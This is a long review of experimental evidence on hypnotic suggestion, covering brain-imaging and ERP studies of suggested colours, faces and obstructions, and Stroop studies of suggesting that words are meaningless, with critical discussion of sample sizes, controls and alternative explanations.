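Kirsch and his colleagues removed the difference in wording by using the original hypnosis wording both with and without an induction. They picked ten students from about 400 they had screened and tested each one both ways on the two patterns that Kosslyn's team had used. The students rated how much color they saw from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers didn't scan anyone's brain.

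After the suggestions, the students reported more color in the gray pattern than in the colored one (F = 6.50, p = .03), so the suggestion affected their reports more than the picture did. In the PET study, the right region also had more blood flow for the gray pattern with color added than for the colored pattern with color drained. The effect on the students' reports was statistically significant without an induction (p = .02) and fell just short of significance with one (p = .09). The induction made no significant difference, but Kirsch and colleagues said that ten people were too few to conclude anything from this last result.

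Another reason for caution is that the researchers told the students beforehand that people can respond to such suggestions "whether or not they have been hypnotized". If expectation drives responses to suggestion, as Kirsch himself thinks it largely does, telling them this would tend to make the results of the two conditions similar. Kosslyn's team had the opposite problem, because their instructions led participants to expect more of themselves under hypnosis.

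State theorists usually reply to experiments like this one that highly hypnotizable people slip into hypnosis as soon as they hear a suggestion, with or without an induction. This claim is hard to refute if the only sign of hypnosis is that the suggestion worked. In the 1960s the psychologist John Chaves pointed out that, if the claim were true, experimenters in every branch of psychology would have to keep checking that their subjects hadn't become hypnotized.

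Kirsch and his colleagues tried to make the claim testable by asking the students to rate their state from 1 (normal) to 4 (deeply hypnotized). The average rating was 1.4 without an induction and 3.1 with one. No students reported being hypnotized without an induction, and all but one student reported it after an induction.

In a second experiment, the team gave seven ordinary suggestions to 136 students they hadn't selected for hypnotizability. Half heard an induction, and the other half heard instructions to stay alert and pull themselves out of anything that felt like hypnosis. The induction group passed slightly more suggestions by the hypnotist's criteria (1.7 against 1.2), but the groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they felt the suggested effects. They differed much more in how hypnotized they said they had felt (1.2 against 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4).

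These ratings make the slipping-into-trance theory less plausible, but they aren't decisive. In the experiment by Kekecs and colleagues, the label "hypnosis" was enough to raise such ratings, so it may have affected the students' ratings in the color experiment too. A state theorist could still say that the students were hypnotized both times and called it hypnosis only once, but that would make the theory impossible to disprove.

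Mazzoni, Rotriquenz and colleagues (2009), in *Suggested visual hallucinations in and out of hypnosis*, gave the same kind of suggestions to 30 highly suggestible people and 8 people of low suggestibility. Only the highly suggestible people reported altered colors, and their reports were roughly the same with and without an induction. They were also the only ones who reported being hypnotized, and only after the induction. Some of them may have been among the ten students tested by Kirsch and colleagues, who described their results as the first data from a continuing study, so it is safer not to count the two papers as independent. These results are still ratings, with the problems that ratings have, but they suggest that the words used in the PET study's hypnosis condition have most of their effect, at least on people's reports, without hypnosis.

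### Suggested color in an fMRI scanner

In *Suggested visual hallucination without hypnosis enhances activity in visual areas*, McGeown, Venneri and colleagues (2012) asked highs and lows to see color in a gray image and shades of gray in a colored one, with and without an induction, while fMRI measured their brain activity. The study included eleven highs and seven lows, according to Dell'Amore (2011) in *People Can Hallucinate Color at Will*.

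The highly suggestible participants reported that they could alter the colors in both tasks, in and out of hypnosis, and did slightly better with an induction. The participants low in suggestibility could not do it either way. The scans were consistent with the reports, showing changes in what McGeown and colleagues describe as "a number of visual areas". They concluded that an induction may improve highly suggestible people's ability to alter colors but isn't necessary for it.

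The two imaging studies broadly agree on where the change happens. McGeown told Dell'Amore that the changes included "color-sensitive regions", and Kosslyn said the new results reinforced his own. But Kosslyn's team had also made a more specific claim about two spots on the fusiform gyrus, that the left one changed only under hypnosis and the other changed without it. Changes somewhere in the visual areas that handle color confirm only the general claim that suggestion affects those areas. Testing the specific claim would require measuring the left spot again, using identical words with and without hypnosis.

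The larger disagreement is about hypnosis. If suggestion without an induction is enough to change activity in color-sensitive areas, the PET result for the left region is less likely to reflect a special state and more likely to reflect the difference in wording. McGeown's result doesn't prove this, because the induction might have a larger effect on one region than the "small benefit" seen in people's reports.

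McGeown also told Dell'Amore that participants have "no way of faking" these changes. This is true if faking means saying "color" and doing nothing else. The claim is much less convincing if people can produce the same changes by imagining color, and activity in the right-hemisphere region in the PET study suggests that they can. Comparing the highs with the lows doesn't settle this, because the lows may have imagined color less vividly or given up sooner.

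These results are compatible with both sides of the state dispute, but state theorists have to give up the claim that hypnosis is necessary for suggested color to affect the color areas. They can still say that an induction strengthens the effect, and they have some separate evidence that it changes brain activity. *Hypnotic induction decreases anterior default mode activity* reported that an induction lowered activity in highs in the front part of the default mode network, a set of regions involved in thinking about oneself and remembering past experience. In lows, it reduced activity in areas involved in alertness. But the change in the default mode network may have nothing to do with color, and some people saw color without an induction, which suggests that it isn't needed.

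The evidence fits non-state theories somewhat better, since they predict that a color area can respond to suggestion without a trance. Leo and Wheatcroft think the two camps disagree less than they seem to, because an induction could produce an altered state through everyday processes such as absorption, the kind of immersion people feel in a good film. That may be right, but the word "state" would then mean much less than Kosslyn's team intended in 2000.

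### Suggested color and imagined color

It is harder to tell whether people given the suggestion see color or just imagine it. Only the PET study compared suggestion with an instruction to visualize color, and its results differed between the two sides of the brain.

Imagined color and suggested color had much the same effect in the right region, but suggestion had a larger effect in the left. Kosslyn's team argued that mental imagery alone could not have produced the left-region result, citing a 1998 study by Howard and colleagues in which ordinary color imagery activated the right fusiform area but not the left.

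This goes further than the evidence allows. A small study can miss weak activity in a region, and even if ordinary imagery doesn't activate the left region, unusually vivid imagery might. If hypnosis helps people imagine more vividly, it could increase activity there without involving a new kind of process. The team published no ratings of how much color participants saw in each scan, so we can't check whether the left region responded to hypnosis or to more vivid imagery. Other researchers have suggested more ordinary explanations for left-sided activity under hypnosis, such as participants putting the suggestion into words or holding it in memory.

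*Synaesthesia-type associations and perceptual changes induced by hypnotic suggestion* raises a related objection to earlier experiments on suggested hallucinations, both with and without hypnosis. Participants had around 30 seconds to create the hallucination, so nobody can know whether they used mental imagery. In the PET study, they told the researchers when they had succeeded in changing the pattern. This sounds like working on an image until it is good enough, whereas responses to suggestion are usually described as happening by themselves.

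An experiment on suggested sound shows why we have to be careful about inferring experience from activity in a brain region. In 1998 Szechtman and colleagues asked 14 highly hypnotizable people under hypnosis to hallucinate a sound during PET scans. The eight who could had more activity in the right anterior cingulate cortex, and the more activity they had there, the clearer and more external the sound seemed. The six who could not had more activity in an area that handles sound. A scientist who saw only the scans and took activity in a sound area to mean hearing would have picked the wrong people. The study was small and tested sound, not color, but it is a concrete example of the problem with reverse inference.

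The blood-flow studies indicate that in some highly hypnotizable people, a suggestion to see color changes activity in brain areas that respond to real color, probably even without an induction. This makes it unlikely that these people are only changing their answers. The studies don't show whether they are seeing color or imagining it very well.

### Has anyone repeated it on a larger scale?

The two imaging studies scanned 19 highs who could do the task, eight in one study and eleven in the other. When eight people are each compared across two conditions, an effect must be larger than about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology, to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. With eleven people, it must still be larger than 0.9 standard deviations. Small studies can miss real effects, and they tend to exaggerate the size of those they find.

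As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger or preregistered replication of either scanning study. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, would be especially useful here because the findings depend so much on the choice of region and on a difference between left and right that the team had not predicted. The closest thing to a replication is the study by McGeown and colleagues, which used a different kind of scanner.

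In a better experiment, researchers would use separate scans to find each person's color regions and give the suggestion in the same words with and without a hypnotic induction. They would recruit people based on general hypnotizability, without first requiring them to succeed at the color task under hypnosis. They would also ask the same people to imagine color as vividly as they could, and to rate how much color they saw in every scan. If the left color region still responded more to the suggestion than to equally vivid imagery, Kosslyn's original claim would be much better supported than it is now.

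Later researchers have mostly turned to a few exceptionally responsive people and to measures that blood flow can't provide. *A Preconscious Neural Mechanism of Hypnotically Altered Colors* measured electrical activity in the brain about a tenth of a second after a shape appeared. *Beyond imagination* (2021) compared suggested sights with imagined ones using adaptation, the change in brain responses with repeated exposure.

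## Do suggested sights affect early brain responses and performance as real sights do?

The blood-flow scans of suggested color were too slow to show whether brain activity changed before people chose an answer. ERPs are fast enough, although even a very early change could come from attention that the person directed in advance. Performance tests provide a separate check, because saying that a black 2 looks green doesn't make it easier to find among black 5s.

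### An early response in one woman

Researchers in Finland tested two very highly hypnotizable women, TS-H and RM, for *A Preconscious Neural Mechanism of Hypnotically Altered Colors* (2013). TS-H scored the maximum of 12 on both the Harvard scale and Form C, and reports vivid hallucinations after suggestions. RM scored 12 on the Harvard scale and 9 on Form C, but doesn't have visual hallucinations.

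Red and blue squares, triangles and circles appeared in random order, about one a second, for 24 milliseconds each. Before each block of 216 shapes, the woman learned which color was the target, and she pressed a button whenever she saw it. Before half the blocks, the researchers hypnotized her, suggested that one shape would always have the target color ("all triangles are red"), suggested that she would forget hearing this, and ended the hypnosis. Before the other half, they asked her to act as if she had received such a suggestion. The important trials were those where the named shape appeared in the other color, such as a blue triangle.

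TS-H pressed the button on 96 percent of these trials after the suggestion and on 44 percent when pretending. RM pressed it on 31 percent after the suggestion and on 95 percent when pretending. She explained that she sometimes saw one color while "my brain said it had a different color". The researchers then suggested to her that all circles were blue and ran two more blocks. She pressed for none of the red circles when told to go only by what she saw, and for 75 percent when told to go by what she felt. She apparently never saw altered colors, although her earlier button presses alone would have suggested that she did about a third of the time.

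In separate sessions, the researchers recorded EEG while the women silently counted the targets. They measured activity at 22 cycles per second over the back of the head, time-locked to each shape's appearance. After the suggestion, TS-H's response between 70 and 120 milliseconds was about twice as strong for the shape named in the suggestion as for the other shapes (1.96 versus 0.88 microvolts). When she pretended, it was no stronger for the named shape (0.99 versus 1.43). The pattern was similar in all three sessions. RM's early response did not change after the suggestion.

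TS-H might have watched for the named shape more closely after the suggestion than when pretending. The researchers checked this with selection negativity, a shift in the ERP that begins about 150 milliseconds after a shape appears and indicates that the person is picking it out from the others. TS-H showed it to about the same degree in both conditions, so she was also attending to the shape when she pretended. This is a good control, although it measures attention slightly later than the effect that attention might explain.

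The researchers propose that TS-H's brain compared each shape with a memory of the suggestion before she was conscious of the shape, and that a match triggered the color change. If so, the 22 Hz response reflects recognition of the shape, not the experience of color. It was stronger for the named shape whatever its color, even when the shape already had the suggested color. A more direct test of suggested color would compare the response to a blue triangle she called red with the response to a truly red one, but the researchers don't report that comparison. The 70-millisecond timing is also approximate, because one cycle at 22 Hz lasts 45 milliseconds and the method spreads each reading over roughly 30 milliseconds in both directions.

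The statistical test (p = .017) compared 18 blocks after suggestion with 18 blocks of pretending, all done by TS-H. It indicates that she would probably show the difference again, but not how many other people would. The researchers say that people like her are very rare. A single case can still refute the claim that suggestion never alters early visual processing, unless something peculiar to her or her testing explains the result.

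Other explanations are possible. TS-H had taken part in earlier studies by the same group and may have known what they hoped to find. She also did poorly when pretending. The researchers think this shows that she couldn't imitate the effect of the suggestion, but she may have tried less hard, which would make pretending a weaker control. While pretending, she had to keep a rule in mind, whereas after the suggestion she said she remembered no rule. The researchers acknowledge they can't prove this amnesia was real. If it was, the two conditions differed in what she was consciously remembering as well as in what she saw.

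Kirjanen (2013), in *A case study of the effects of posthypnotic suggestion*, studied the same two women and had three other people pretend to respond to the suggestion. Suggestion and pretending produced clearly different behavior, but the difference was less clear in two later ERP peaks, the N2 and P3. Kirjanen also worked on the 22 Hz study, so this is not an independent replication.

### Suggested faces and imagined faces

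*Beyond imagination* describes an experiment that tested more people and compared suggested sights with both imagined and real ones. It relied on adaptation, the brain's tendency to respond less to the second of two similar pictures seen in quick succession. This may happen because the neurons that handled the first picture are tired or because fewer of them respond. The size of the second response therefore indicates how the first picture affected the visual system. Researchers can use this method even when the first picture is hallucinated.

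They measured the N170, a negative peak that appears about 170 milliseconds after a picture and is particularly sensitive to faces. In 2008, Ganis and Schendan found that seeing a face reduced the N170 to the next face, whereas imagining a face increased it. They reasoned that imagery activates visual areas from the top down, through memory and attention, and does not make the neurons that respond to incoming signals less responsive.

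The team screened 130 students and analyzed 14 who were very highly hypnotizable. Seven, whom the researchers called hallucinators, had passed the Harvard scale's imaginary fly test, in which the hypnotist suggests that a fly is present. The other seven had failed it. Everyone first studied photographs of celebrities and objects. In each trial a name appeared, followed by a gray oval. In the suggestion condition, the hypnotist had told participants that the face would appear in the oval by itself, and they pressed a key when they saw it. In the imagery condition they pressed the key when they had a clear mental picture, and in the third condition they pressed it when a real picture appeared. A fifth of a second after the key press, they saw a real face. The table gives the average N170 to that face in microvolts, where a more negative number means a stronger response.

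| First face | Hallucinators, right side | Hallucinators, left side | Non-hallucinators, right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Imagined | −2.6 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| Suggested | −4.2 | −2.3 | −2.6 |

Suggested and imagined faces had significantly different effects only in the hallucinators, and only on the right side of the head. A computer program trained to distinguish the two conditions from the EEG also succeeded only with data from the hallucinators' right-side electrodes. The researchers concluded that hallucinating a face involves more top-down activation of visual areas than imagining one.

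A real face greatly reduced the response to the next face, an imagined face did not, and a suggested face was followed by the largest response of all. This is evidence that suggestion does something that an ordinary request to imagine doesn't. It is also evidence against the idea that suggested faces work like real ones, because by this measure they were less like real faces than imagined faces were.

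The difference may come from how vivid the images were. The hallucinators rated the suggested faces 8.9 out of 10 for vividness and the non-hallucinators rated them 4.6, where 10 meant the image seemed to be really on the screen. But the researchers collected ratings only for the suggested faces, and only once, at the end, so we can't tell whether the hallucinators' imagined faces were less vivid, or whether equally vivid imagery would have produced the same N170.

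The suggested faces also took about as long to appear as the imagined ones, averaging 3.8 seconds across all 14 people, against 3.5 seconds for imagery and 0.9 seconds for real pictures. We'd expect a face that appears by itself to take less time. Everyone also seems to have done the conditions in the same order, with suggestion first, so fatigue or familiarity could have affected the comparison. The order should have affected the non-hallucinators as well, but with seven people in each group, the evidence that the groups differed was borderline (p = .046).

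The evidence does not place hypnotic hallucination in the right hemisphere alone. In the PET study by Kosslyn's team, hypnosis made a difference in the left color region. In *Left hemisphere superiority for event-related potential effects of hypnotic obstruction*, Jasiukaitis, Nouriani and Spiegel (1996) suggested to 22 highly hypnotizable people that something blocked one side of their view, and found stronger effects in the left hemisphere. The result for faces may reflect only the brain's usual tendency to respond to faces more strongly on the right.

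### A suggested obstruction

A suggestion might also hide something that is there. In 1985, Spiegel and colleagues suggested to highly hypnotizable people that a cardboard box blocked their view of a screen. Their N2 and P3, two later peaks in the brain's response that researchers associate with selective attention, became smaller.

Franz, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Suggested visual blockade during hypnosis*, reanalyzed the larger experiment with the suggested wooden board. Its 60 participants, 20 each of low, medium and high suggestibility, watched about 540 colored shapes and silently counted the targets. A tenth of the shapes were targets, another tenth were a different rare shape that participants were supposed to ignore, and the rest were a common shape. Everyone did this once under hypnosis with the suggested board and once without hypnosis or the suggestion.

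Participants counted 93 percent of the targets in the ordinary condition and about 73 percent with the suggested board. Highly suggestible participants missed an average of 43 percent with the board, and some participants counted none.

The N1 and the P2, which peaked at 115 and 231 milliseconds, did not differ significantly between the conditions for any shape. With the suggested board, the later P3b was considerably smaller for the targets and slightly smaller for the common shape, but not significantly different for the rare shape that participants were ignoring. According to the abstract of the first analysis of these data, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Obstructing the 'Inner Eye'*, the P3b shrank by about 37 percent. A smaller P3b was associated with worse counting, most strongly in people who reported that the board seemed real. According to Brain Products' *The Power of mind*, a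 summary of that analysis, hypnosis accounted for only 6 percent of the variation in the P3b, while the type of shape accounted for 49 percent.

A real board would have eliminated the responses to every shape from the N1 onward, and nobody could have counted anything. The suggested board left the early responses apparently intact, and highly suggestible participants still counted more than half of the targets. The suggestion also affected responses to the rare shape that people had to count much more than responses to the equally rare one they had to ignore, whereas a real board would have blocked both. Franz and colleagues conclude that the suggestion didn't suppress perceptual processing. They think participants' attention came and went, perhaps because the researchers had asked them both to see nothing and to count what they saw. Some people reported an obstruction that seemed real, but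 on average their early brain responses showed no sign of one.

This experiment also shows why timing matters when we interpret blood flow. The researchers used the scalp recordings to estimate where the P3b came from, and found that the response to targets in the occipital fusiform gyrus, an area involved in analyzing shape and color, fell by more than half under the suggestion. These estimates are approximate. But if the fall was real, a PET scan might have shown reduced activity in a visual area, which could easily have been read as blocked vision. In the ERPs, the reduction came at least 320 milliseconds after the shape appeared, when the brain was categorizing it and treating it as something to count.

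Even the late effect is hard to attribute to the suggestion. Participants received an induction and a suggestion in one condition and neither in the other, so relaxation or drowsiness could have reduced the P3b. The reduction differed between lows, mediums and highs in the first analysis, which used fewer electrodes, but not significantly in the reanalysis. Nobody was asked to pretend that a board was there, and in the deafness experiment, pretending reduced the P3b about as much as hypnosis did. A smaller P3b therefore doesn't show that people saw less.

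There is a little evidence of earlier effects. *An Electrophysiological and Psychophysical Analysis of Hypnotic Visual Hallucinations* reports an experiment in which highly hypnotizable people decided whether strings of letters were words, first normally and then under four kinds of suggested hallucination. Overall, the hallucinations didn't change the brain's responses. A suggested obstruction reduced several peaks, including an early one called the P1, but only in what the paper calls "more liberal analyses". The wording of a suggestion may also matter. *Cortical event-related potentials show the structure of hypnotic suggestions is crucial* (1999) compared suggestions that something blocked a stimulus with suggestions that the stimulus was gone, and reported that the effect on a late peak depended on which one people heard.

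### Looking for a shape in suggested colors

If suggested colors behave like real ones, they should help people with tasks that real colors make easier. Anderson, Seth and colleagues (2014) tested this with 14 highs in *Can grapheme-color synesthesia be induced by hypnosis?* In grapheme-color synesthesia, letters or digits evoke colors, which some people see on the page. The participants searched arrays of black 5s for a square, rectangle, triangle or diamond made of black 2s. The researchers hypnotized them and suggested that the 2s were vividly green and the 5s vividly red. A green shape among red digits is easy to spot, so anyone who saw these colors should have found the shape more often.

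The suggestion did not improve performance. Participants identified the shape 63.2 percent of the time with the suggestion and 67.2 percent without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. There was room for improvement, since accuracy was 47 percent when the array appeared for one second and 79 percent when it appeared for four. Even participants who reported color on many trials did no better with the suggestion.

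These participants reported colors that were more intense and covered more of the digits on trials where they had found the shape. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people found the shape first and saw the color afterwards. Alternatively, finding the shape may have influenced the ratings, because participants rated the colors only after choosing an answer.

A common problem is that participants hold back in the ordinary condition so that hypnosis looks better. To avoid this, the researchers didn't mention hypnosis until just before the hypnosis condition. This protected only the half who did the ordinary condition first, but holding back would have made suggestion appear to help, and they found no such benefit.

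The test may be too hard to detect a faint color. In the largest earlier study, 36 people with natural synaesthesia found only 41 percent of the shapes, though that was more than other people found. Another study found no advantage for synaesthetes. The result therefore doesn't rule out that participants saw some color, but it does suggest that they didn't see the vivid red and green digits the hypnotist had described, because such colors would have made the task much easier.

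An earlier experiment found that suggested colors affect performance, but there are reasons to doubt that result. In 2009 Cohen Kadosh and colleagues used posthypnotic suggestions to associate digits with colors and then asked people to find a black digit on a colored background. When the background matched the suggested color, people found far fewer digits, as they would if the digit were really that color. But people can do worse on a task on purpose or without realizing it. Anderson and colleagues also point out that the decline was suspiciously large. The hypnotized people were correct on about 20 percent of matching trials and 90 percent of the others, whereas a person with natural synaesthesia scored 88 and 96 percent on a harder version of the task, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

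### Naming suggested colors without slowing down

*Synaesthesia-type associations and perceptual changes induced by hypnotic suggestion* (2017) tested for a delay that people would find hard to hide. Participants named the colors of 25 symbols on a screen as quickly as they could. The hypnotist had suggested that circles, crosses and squares always had particular colors. Someone who sees a cross as blue should name its color as quickly as any other, while someone who sees the real color and has to remember the suggestion should be slower.

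Four highly hypnotizable people did the task, and five other people pretended to have received the suggestion. The symbols with a suggested color appeared 78 times in total.

| Participant | Named in the suggested color (of 78) | Seconds per array, before the suggestion | Seconds per array, after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 77 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| S2 | 8, each then corrected | 16.6 | 149.7 |
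| S3 | 68 | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| S4 | 3 | 20.9 | 34.1 |
| Pretenders (average of 5) | 76.8 | 15.0 | 21.6 |

S1 named almost every symbol in the suggested color without slowing down, and eye tracking showed that she looked at these symbols for less time than at the others. She said she remembered no suggestions and that every round had felt the same. When the researchers showed her a video of her answers, she wondered if it was real.

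S3 also gave mostly suggested colors (for 68 symbols), but she reported actually seeing them only on the crosses. She wasn't always sure about the circles and squares. Her eye movements fit this account, since she looked at crosses for about 0.2 seconds less than at the other symbols with a suggested color.

S2 and S4 said they saw the real colors, but the suggestion still interfered with naming them. S2 felt a strong urge to name the suggested color, and resisting it to name the one she saw made her about nine times slower. S4 remembered the suggestions and didn't want to follow them, but still had trouble finding the right word. The researchers concluded that three of the four highs had formed a strong association between symbol and color, but only S1 reported the full suggested experience, and S3 reported it for one symbol in three.

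Four people low in hypnotizability heard the same suggestions and named the real colors throughout. The pretenders gave almost as many suggested colors as S1, but each of them slowed down, and they described repeating the instructions to themselves or memorizing the picture that showed the colors. The researchers then offered €50 to anyone who could name the suggested colors faster than they had originally named the real ones. Everyone tried, with hints to help them remember, but nobody succeeded.

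S1's result is the best evidence in these studies that a suggested color can behave like a real one, but it is less clear because she was slow even before the suggestion. She took 24.7 seconds then, longer than any other high or low and longer than the pretenders' average. After the suggestion she took 24.3 seconds, while the pretenders, who were deliberately remembering the colors, took 21.6. She may therefore have had time to do the same without it showing in her times. She lacked the long gazes that would normally reveal such effort, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. S1 may also be the same woman as TS-H, because her amnesia and complete response resemble TS-H's and the team included two of the researchers who had tested TS-H.

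## Does the suggestion that words are meaningless stop people from reading them?

Most adults can't look at the word RED without reading it, even when reading it slows them down. In 2002 the neuroscientist Amir Raz and his colleagues told highly hypnotizable people that the words they were about to see would be gibberish, and found that the words no longer slowed them down. Independent laboratories have repeated this experiment more often than any of the color studies, but they disagree about what the suggestion does.

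### How the Stroop task works

The task dates from 1935 and carries the name of the psychologist who published it. A word appears in colored letters, and the person names the color or presses a key for it while ignoring the word. Congruent trials pair a word with its own color (RED in red). Incongruent trials pair it with a different color (RED in blue), and neutral trials use an unrelated word such as KNIFE, or a row of Xs. Researchers then compute two differences between response times:

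interference = incongruent − neutral

facilitation = neutral − congruent

In *Hypnotic control of attention in the Stroop task*, MacLeod and Sheehan (2003) reported data from one highly hypnotizable man they had tested in Australia in 1985. He named the color of a bar that appeared just above a word. In an ordinary block of trials, his median time was 602 milliseconds when the word clashed with the bar's color, 509 when a row of Xs replaced the word, and 512 when the word matched. Clashing words slowed him by 93 milliseconds compared with the Xs, and matching words didn't speed him up. That isn't unusual, because the speedup from matching words, called facilitation, is small and unreliable.

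When people answer aloud, interference in the standard Stroop task can reach 100 to 200 milliseconds, and practice and effort don't eliminate it. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* (Palfi, Parris and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which cash rewards reduced the effect by only about 10 milliseconds, or not at all.

This makes the task useful for testing suggestions. Anyone can say that a word looks like gibberish, but few people can stop the word from slowing them down. However, interference is the difference between response times on hard and easy trials, so a person can also shrink it by slowing down on the easy ones. MacLeod and Sheehan's data, in milliseconds, show what that might look like.

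| Block | Congruent | Neutral | Incongruent | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (just before hypnosis) | 512 | 509 | 602 | 93 |
| Told he could not read, no induction | 628 | 702 | 739 | 37 |
| Told he could not read, under hypnosis | 638 | 653 | 651 | −2 |

MacLeod and Sheehan found the hypnosis result impressive. They had included congruent trials to detect whether their only participant was slowing down on the Xs, which would make facilitation abnormally large. Facilitation was abnormally large without an induction (74 milliseconds) but not under hypnosis (15 milliseconds). But under hypnosis he also slowed down on the congruent trials, by 126 milliseconds, and was 49 milliseconds slower than before even on the clashing words. Someone who answered every trial at the same slow pace would produce much the same figures. They never tested anyone else, because a strike by power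 workers shut down their computers for the last two weeks of MacLeod's stay.

Faster responses to the clashing words would be better evidence, because people can't produce them by deliberately slowing down on the other words. Palfi and colleagues report that highly suggestible people do respond faster to the clashing words after the suggestion devised by Raz's group.

### Gibberish on cue

Raz, Shapiro and colleagues (2002), in *Hypnotic Suggestion and the Modulation of Stroop Interference*, tested 16 highly suggestible and 16 less suggestible people, both in their ordinary state and under a posthypnotic suggestion. The suggestion was that when the experimenter clapped, they would clearly see "meaningless symbols" on the screen, like the characters of a foreign language they didn't know, but be able to attend only to the ink color. Stroop interference disappeared in the highly suggestible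 group and did not fall significantly in the other. Raz and colleagues concluded that this challenges the dominant view that skilled readers can't help recognizing words.

The less suggestible group heard the same words and had the same practice, so practice alone can't explain the change. Interference may not have disappeared altogether, because an effect too small to be statistically significant could remain. Palfi and colleagues estimate that the suggestion usually reduces interference by about half.

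A harder problem is that the suggestion combined the idea that the words were gibberish with instructions to attend to the ink color, answer quickly and accurately, and expect the game to be easy. Any of these instructions could make someone faster, and a person could follow all of them while still reading every word.

Participants could also have deliberately slowed down when they had not received the suggestion. Palfi and colleagues raise this possibility about a 1988 experiment by Sheehan, Donovan and MacLeod, in which hypnotized highs got faster on clashing words after learning to focus on part of the word. That experiment did not test the same strategy without hypnosis, so participants might have held back in the ordinary condition. For this to explain Raz's result, highs would have had to slow down only on the clashing words, which came up in random order, and by a believable amount.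 It seems more likely that they tried harder after the suggestion.

### Brain scans with and without the suggestion

In 2005 Raz, Jin Fan and Michael Posner combined the suggestion with brain recordings. Bower's *Hypnosis subdues the visual brain* reports that they tested 16 adults, half of them easily hypnotizable ("highs") and half not ("lows"). Scientific American's *Scans Show How Hypnosis Affects Brain Activity* reports that the highs were faster and more accurate than the lows after the suggestion. On fMRI, the highs then had less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) and visual areas than they did without the suggestion, and less than the lows. Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Hypnosis and Attention / Conflict*, a summary of this research, adds that interference disappeared while the researchers recorded event-related potentials (ERPs) but only shrank in the scanner. The ERPs also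 differed over the back of the head, where the brain processes visual information. Raz and his colleagues inferred that the suggestion had altered early visual activity, which reduced conflict in the ACC.

Raz told BioEd Online that "This was not social compliance, this was actually happening at the brain level", but social compliance happens in the brain too, so the participants' speed on the hard trials is better evidence against it than the scans are.

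The fall in ACC activity adds little to the evidence from reaction times. The ACC responds to conflict between answers, so anything that reduced the conflict should also have reduced its activity, whether people had stopped reading, looked away or become better at resisting the wrong answer. The fall in the visual areas is more informative, because those areas handle the word before anyone chooses a key. But attention also affects them, and the researchers proposed that the highs had paid much less focused attention to what they saw. A general fall in attention should have made color naming worse, since the colors were in the same letters as the words, but the highs got faster.

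In Raz's experiments the suggestion came after an induction, and the comparison condition had neither. Egner, Jamieson and Gruzelier (2005), in *Hypnosis decouples cognitive control from conflict monitoring processes of the frontal lobe*, studied an induction with no suggestion about the words. They scanned 11 highs and 11 lows with and without hypnosis, in counterbalanced order, and played a recorded induction in the scanner. Participants saw "red" or "green" printed in red or green, and reported the word in some blocks and the color in others.

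Under hypnosis, conflict-related activity in the ACC rose in highly hypnotizable people and was higher than in people with low hypnotizability. The interaction between group and condition was significant (F = 6.27, p < .05). Yet hypnosis did not change reaction times or accuracy in the scanner, or activity in a left frontal region that was more active during color naming. Egner and colleagues interpreted this as a breakdown in coordination between the regions that detect conflict and those that respond to it. The EEG evidence for their interpretation is modest. In separate sessions two to four weeks later, fast rhythms at the middle and left front of the head became less synchronized in the highly hypnotizable group and more synchronized in the other group, but only on the hardest trials and in one of five frequency bands.

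ACC activity rose after an induction with no suggestion about words, and fell after the suggestion that words were gibberish. The induction therefore probably didn't cause the fall that Raz's group saw. The two results don't contradict each other, because Raz's participants had come out of hypnosis before they did the task. Egner and colleagues thought that specific instructions might allow highly hypnotizable people to resolve conflict unusually well even though an induction alone does not. In their study, ACC activity rose while performance stayed the same, which is a reason not to treat it as a measure of interference.

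### The same effect without hypnosis

Raz's group reported in 2006 that the suggestion also works without hypnosis. According to Hypnosis and Suggestion, the suggestion alone "at least partially" removed the Stroop effect. *Temporal Constraints of the Word Blindness Posthypnotic Suggestion on Stroop Task Performance* (Parris, Dienes and Hodgson, 2012) describes it as apparently just as effective without hypnosis as with it. Parris and Dienes found in 2013 that the suggestion had a larger effect on more suggestible people even without an induction.

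A 2006 study by Iani and colleagues appeared to show that hypnosis was necessary. It used a related task, the flanker task, in which people identify a letter while ignoring the letters on either side. Those letters slow people down when they call for a different answer. Eight highs and eight lows received the posthypnotic suggestion that the central letter would capture their gaze like a magnet. This reduced interference in the highs, but another eight highs who heard a similar suggestion without hypnosis still showed interference.

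The two suggestions differed, though. The one without hypnosis asked people to "try to ignore" the other letters and warned that these could easily mislead them. As in the PET study of suggested color, people given the weaker wording had less reason to expect success. The researchers also excluded three people who did not comply with the posthypnotic suggestion but, as Hypnosis and Suggestion notes, did not report compliance in the other group. Responses were generally slower after the posthypnotic suggestion, so this experiment lacks the faster responses that make the Stroop result convincing.

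A more demanding test is whether people can produce the effect on purpose. *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, by Palfi, Parris and colleagues, compared three conditions in highly suggestible people: the usual posthypnotic suggestion, a request to imagine the words as meaningless characters, and a request not to imagine them that way. The participants expected the suggestion and the request to imagine to work equally well, so the comparison avoids the weakness of the flanker and PET studies.

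Both the suggestion and the request reduced interference, and the data favored equal reductions. A pilot study with 33 highly suggestible people had given moderate evidence that the suggestion worked better, but the researchers had not preregistered that study or fixed in advance when to stop collecting data. The two conditions did feel different to people, who said they had more control over the effect when following the request. They described the request's effect mostly as imagination and the suggestion's mostly as perception.

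The highs in this study could reduce interference when asked to, without needing to feel that it was happening by itself. This is strong evidence against the claim by Raz's group that the suggestion gives people a kind of control they don't have voluntarily. It also fits cold control theory, which holds that hypnotized people do the same thing on purpose without being aware of intending it. How imagining gibberish reduces interference is still unexplained.

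### Looking away, blurring and trying harder

*Posthypnotic suggestion and the modulation of Stroop interference under cycloplegia* (Raz, Landzberg and colleagues, 2003) tested whether people avoid the word by moving or unfocusing their eyes. Participants received eye drops that temporarily disable the muscles used for focusing, and wore lenses so that they could see the words clearly. The researchers videotaped their eyes. The suggestion still reduced interference in highs, and judges who watched the videos couldn't tell highs from lows.

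Palfi and colleagues did not find this conclusive. Some ability to focus can survive the drops, especially in young people, and the researchers who used them did not check that participants had lost it. A judge watching a video may also miss an eye movement of a few letters.

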